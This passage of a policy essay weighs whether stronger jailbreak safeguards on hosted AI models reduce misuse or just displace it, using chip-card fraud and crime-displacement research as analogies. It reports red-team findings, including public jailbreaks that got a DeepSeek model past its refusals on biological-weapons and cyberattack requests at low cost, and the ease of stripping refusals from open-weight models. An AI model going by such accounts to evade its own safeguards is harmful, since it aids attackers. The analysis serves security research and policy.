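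AI companies would find it hard to copy these systems exactly. A spammer gains nothing by stealing a blocklist of internet addresses, but a leaked jailbreak gives attackers something they would otherwise have to pay to find. Companies can also apply a shared blocklist automatically, whereas they have to test a shared jailbreak on their own models and may have to train a classifier. They could reduce the risk of leaks by sharing trained classifiers or descriptions of a technique instead, though recipients might find a description harder to act on than the jailbreak itself.

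The Forum lists other reasons why companies hold back information, including fear of penalties, lawsuits and helping a competitor. Companies would share less if telling another company about a jailbreak could mean they had to report it to the government. The Forum therefore recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting.

Takedown companies had similar worries about competition, but the banks that hired them could have insisted on sharing. The victims of jailbreaks are rarely the developer's customers, so they usually have no contract they could threaten to cancel. Governments and large business customers have more influence, and could refuse to buy a model unless its developer shares the jailbreaks it finds.

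SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum, which plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. The weaker companies may already have enough information, though. The components that FAR.AI used to jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were mostly public already, and Google was a member of the Forum. Alongside those results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defenses that other developers already use. A company could adopt it without waiting for competitors to share their lists of jailbreaks.

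## Checking whether attackers have moved elsewhere

If fewer people jailbreak a company's model after it strengthens its safeguards, the attackers may have given up, or they may have moved to another company's model, which criminologists call displacement. The company can't tell which from its own records, because attacks on its model fall either way. Card companies faced the same problem when they put chips in cards, and central banks and banking associations have published enough data to partly answer whether the fraud moved elsewhere.

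### How chips moved card fraud online

A magnetic stripe gives the shop's terminal the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working copy of the card. A chip generates a new code for each payment. According to Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, this makes the information virtually impossible to copy or reuse.

The chip helps only if the shop's terminal can read it, and shops had little reason to buy new terminals while the issuing bank paid for counterfeit fraud. American card networks therefore announced that from 1 October 2015 the merchant would bear the loss if the card had a chip and the terminal couldn't accept it. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips, or neither had. Less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments used chips in 2015, and nearly 90% did in 2022.

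American losses from counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2018). Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud* reports a much larger fall, but its figure comes from Visa and covers only merchants that accepted chips, so it leaves out the shops where counterfeit cards still worked.

*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) examines countries that adopted chip cards before the United States (EMV is the technical standard for these cards). In Britain, counterfeit fraud had dropped to £47.6 million by 2010. Total card fraud then rose from £365 million that year to £618 million in 2016, mostly because criminals used stolen card details online or by telephone, where no terminal reads the chip. Australian shops that didn't accept chips became liable for counterfeit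 fraud in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept them. Counterfeit fraud rose in the meantime because criminals used copied cards at cash machines, then fell sharply in 2017.

Criminals also took copies of British cards to countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, and King thought the spread of chips in the United States was a likely reason. By 2025 these losses had fallen to £4.7 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Purchases made remotely with stolen card details cost £423.5 million that year, or 71% of all card fraud losses.

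#### How much of the fraud moved

Online fraud would have grown even without chip cards, because people were shopping online more. Fraud rates allow for this by dividing losses by spending. King reports that between 2015 and 2016 the American rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points for in-person payments and rose from 15.5 to 18.7 for remote ones.

In-person fraud came to about $2.9 billion in 2016, roughly $0.9 billion less than it would have been at the 2015 rate. Remote fraud came to nearly $4.6 billion, roughly $0.8 billion more than at the 2015 rate. If chips caused the entire rise in the remote rate, almost nine-tenths of the in-person saving was lost to remote fraud.

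But the remote fraud rate was already rising. In another Kansas City Fed article, Hayashi found that on the largest debit card networks it rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, an average of 1.3 points a year. It rose by less than two points over the next two years. If the rate for all cards would have risen by 1.3 points in 2016 without chips, the displaced share drops from nine-tenths to about half. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, which nobody can test directly.

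American criminals also had less reason to move than those elsewhere. Some terminals read the magnetic stripe when a chip doesn't work, so counterfeiters damage the chip. On the largest debit networks, the counterfeit fraud rate was 9.0 basis points in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021. Most payments on these networks didn't require a PIN, and the fraud rate for lost and stolen cards almost tripled.

American debit card fraud rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the newest official data, in the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Counterfeit cards still accounted for 17.5% of fraud in 2023. Remote payments made up almost half of spending and 54.3% of fraud. That gap is much larger in Europe, where chips prevented more of the fraud in shops. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and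 central bank (ECB), found that remote payments made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 and 83% of card fraud.

Fraud has since begun to move again. France cut its remote fraud rate by having more online shoppers prove their identity, and other European countries now require similar checks. UK Finance reports that criminals respond by tricking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that approve a payment. In Europe, the share of fraudulent bank transfers, by value, in which the criminal manipulated the payer grew from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024.

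Criminals still lost something with each move. British card fraud fell from 8.4 basis points of spending in 2016 to 5.7 in 2025. Remote fraud hit more than twice as many cards in 2025 as in 2016, but fraudsters took slightly less money in total because the average loss per card fell from £300 to £132.

### Displacement in other crimes

Card fraud may move more readily than most crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations that could have revealed it. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had applied the measure, which the paper calls diffusion of benefit. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction at the target.

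The percentages are only a general guide, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which says that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Evaluators can also find displacement only where they look, so a study of neighbouring streets would miss a burglar who had switched to card fraud.

Jailbreakers, like card thieves, can switch targets more easily than burglars can. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn which houses are empty and which streets the police patrol. A card thief already has a number that works online, and an attacker refused by one model can paste the same request into another within seconds. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how good the other model is.

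### The most an attacker would pay

An attacker who can use an unguarded model won't pay any price for a jailbreak. Let *G* be what the attacker would earn with the jailbroken model after paying its ordinary fees, *U* what they would earn with the best unguarded model, and *R* the cost of running that model. The most they would pay for the jailbreak is

*G* − (*U* − *R*)

Suppose a fraud would earn $10,000 with the guarded model and $6,000 with an unguarded one that costs $500 to run. The attacker can make $5,500 without a jailbreak, so they would pay at most $4,500 for one. If safeguards raise the price of a jailbreak from $5,000 to $50,000, this attacker does nothing differently, because they had already switched to the unguarded model at $5,000.

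Some attackers would give up instead of switching. Fraud also takes time and carries a risk of prison, and suppose 1,000 attackers value these costs at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. With a free jailbreak, the fraud would pay for all of them. If they have to use the unguarded model, it pays only for the 550 whose other costs are below $5,500. The table shows what happens as open-weight models improve:

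| Earnings with the unguarded model | Most an attacker would pay for a jailbreak | Attackers who give up if they can't afford one | Attackers who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $7,500 | 750 | 250 |
| $6,000 | $4,500 | 450 | 550 |
| $8,000 | $2,500 | 250 | 750 |
| $9,500 | $1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The same safeguard therefore prevents three-quarters of the frauds in the first row and a tenth in the last, even though the guarded model is the same. FAR.AI's minimum price for jailbreaking the two best-defended models in its test, $14,200, is higher than every ceiling in the table.

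The table assumes that *G* stays at $10,000. That is reasonable for a scam, where a better model may not make the messages much more convincing. For finding software flaws, each new hosted model may raise *G* as fast as open-weight models raise *U*, in which case the gap would persist. Anthropic bases its restrictions partly on this gap, since it tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

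### How good the substitutes are

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) estimates that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, have historically trailed the leading hosted ones by about six months to a year. The estimate comes from an index that combines many tests of general ability. On some tasks, recent models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were already competitive by July 2026. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to the gap for a particular crime, which could be zero or well over a year.

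Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs little. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three jailbreaks worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every area, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The slowest took two and a half hours. At $100 an hour, the jailbreaks cost between $25 and $250 each.

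The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker would lose little of *U*. The researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could still have blocked these jailbreaks. The test shows how easily the safeguards fail, but not how much an attacker could achieve with the answers.

Running costs may not deter attackers either. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that a later version of the model refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. The two closed models cost the most per success. Fireworks sells access to DeepSeek's model, so it had an interest in that result.

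An attacker may not need an open-weight model. FAR.AI found that the price of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading hosted models. Suppose a weakly guarded hosted model would earn the fraudster $9,500 after fees, and a jailbreak for it costs $300. The fraudster can make $9,200 with that model, and so would pay at most $800 to jailbreak the better-defended one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that, because attackers can switch models, everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest leading model they can reach. But the developer of a hosted model can still improve its safeguards, and its customers would get the improvement immediately.

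### Why safeguards don't reach a downloaded model

An attacker who downloads a model can run it on their own or rented computers. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to ban. The attacker can leave out any classifiers the developer recommends. If the developer releases a more resistant version, the attacker can keep using the old one.

Attackers also benefit from time, because even if a model resists every known way of removing its refusals when it is released, researchers and criminals can keep working on the same files for years. Rescorla notes that people already share uncensored versions of popular open-weight models, and that removing the refusals reduces a model's ability only slightly.

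The largest open-weight models need specialized hardware, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts. An attacker who loses access can switch hosts or rent the hardware, and either option adds to *R*.

### Whether strong safeguards only redirect misuse

Rescorla concludes that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." Rescorla considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but argues that well-funded attackers can always turn to open-weight models, even without expertise in AI. At best, safeguards force these attackers to find their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. Rescorla therefore recommends concentrating on the harm that follows from misuse.

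Even slightly worse results can prevent many attacks, because small losses of accuracy add up over a long attack if the attacker can't retry failed steps. Switching models also takes effort, and some attackers may give up. FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker who tries several models may find a weak one, settle for something less harmful, or attract enough attention to get caught. Novices are the most likely to give up, though the low cost of jailbreaking DeepSeek's model suggests that a determined novice wouldn't need long.

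The strongest argument for safeguards is that they delay attackers. Suppose a new hosted model can find a dangerous kind of software flaw, and defenders use it to repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If an open-weight model gains the same ability after six months, 53% of the systems will still be vulnerable, compared with 28% if it takes a year. Safeguards that work until then prevent many attacks, even if every attacker later switches to the open-weight model. The delay is less useful if defenders don't use it, or if the defense takes many years to build, as it might against a new biological weapon.

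Rescorla's argument is most convincing for scams and simple malware, which open-weight models can already produce well enough. It is weaker for attacks that need an ability only the best hosted models have, because attackers don't yet have a substitute to switch to.

### What evidence would decide

The existing evidence fits both views. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs mostly used closed models, which might mean open-weight models were poor substitutes. But most of those attackers got what they asked for from the closed models without much trouble, so they had little reason to switch. Anthropic found almost all its cases of misuse on models other than Fable and Mythos. Attackers may have moved to the company's less guarded models, or they may have been using those models all along.

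A better test would compare misuse across several companies before and after one of them strengthens its safeguards. Suppose successful attacks using its model fall from 1,000 to 200 a month. Meanwhile, attacks using other models rise from 600 to 850, although they would have reached only 650 on the earlier trend. The extra 200 attacks offset a quarter of the 800 that stopped, leaving a net reduction of 600. Developers would have to share their counts, which would omit any attacks they failed to detect. Nobody can count the misuse of downloaded models, so investigators would have to estimate it from seized computers and exposed logs.

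The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a natural experiment, because every user lost the model for almost three weeks. Other developers could check whether misuse of their own models rose during that time. But Anthropic has found so little misuse of Fable that any increase may be too small to detect.

Researchers could also measure the gap between models in a controlled trial. They would ask people of similar skill to carry out a harmless version of an attack, such as breaking into a practice network. One group would use a leading hosted model without its safeguards, another would use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a third would use no AI. If the first two groups did about equally well, safeguards on the hosted model would be preventing little of that kind of attack. Researchers would need to repeat the trial every few months as new models come out.

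Prices in criminal markets may already offer some evidence of whether attackers have moved elsewhere. If a reseller can charge $100 a month for a jailbroken hosted model while an uncensored open-weight one costs $30, its customers think the hosted model is worth at least $70 a month more. A shrinking premium would suggest that open-weight models are catching up for those customers' purposes, but it could also mean that jailbreaks have become cheaper to find.
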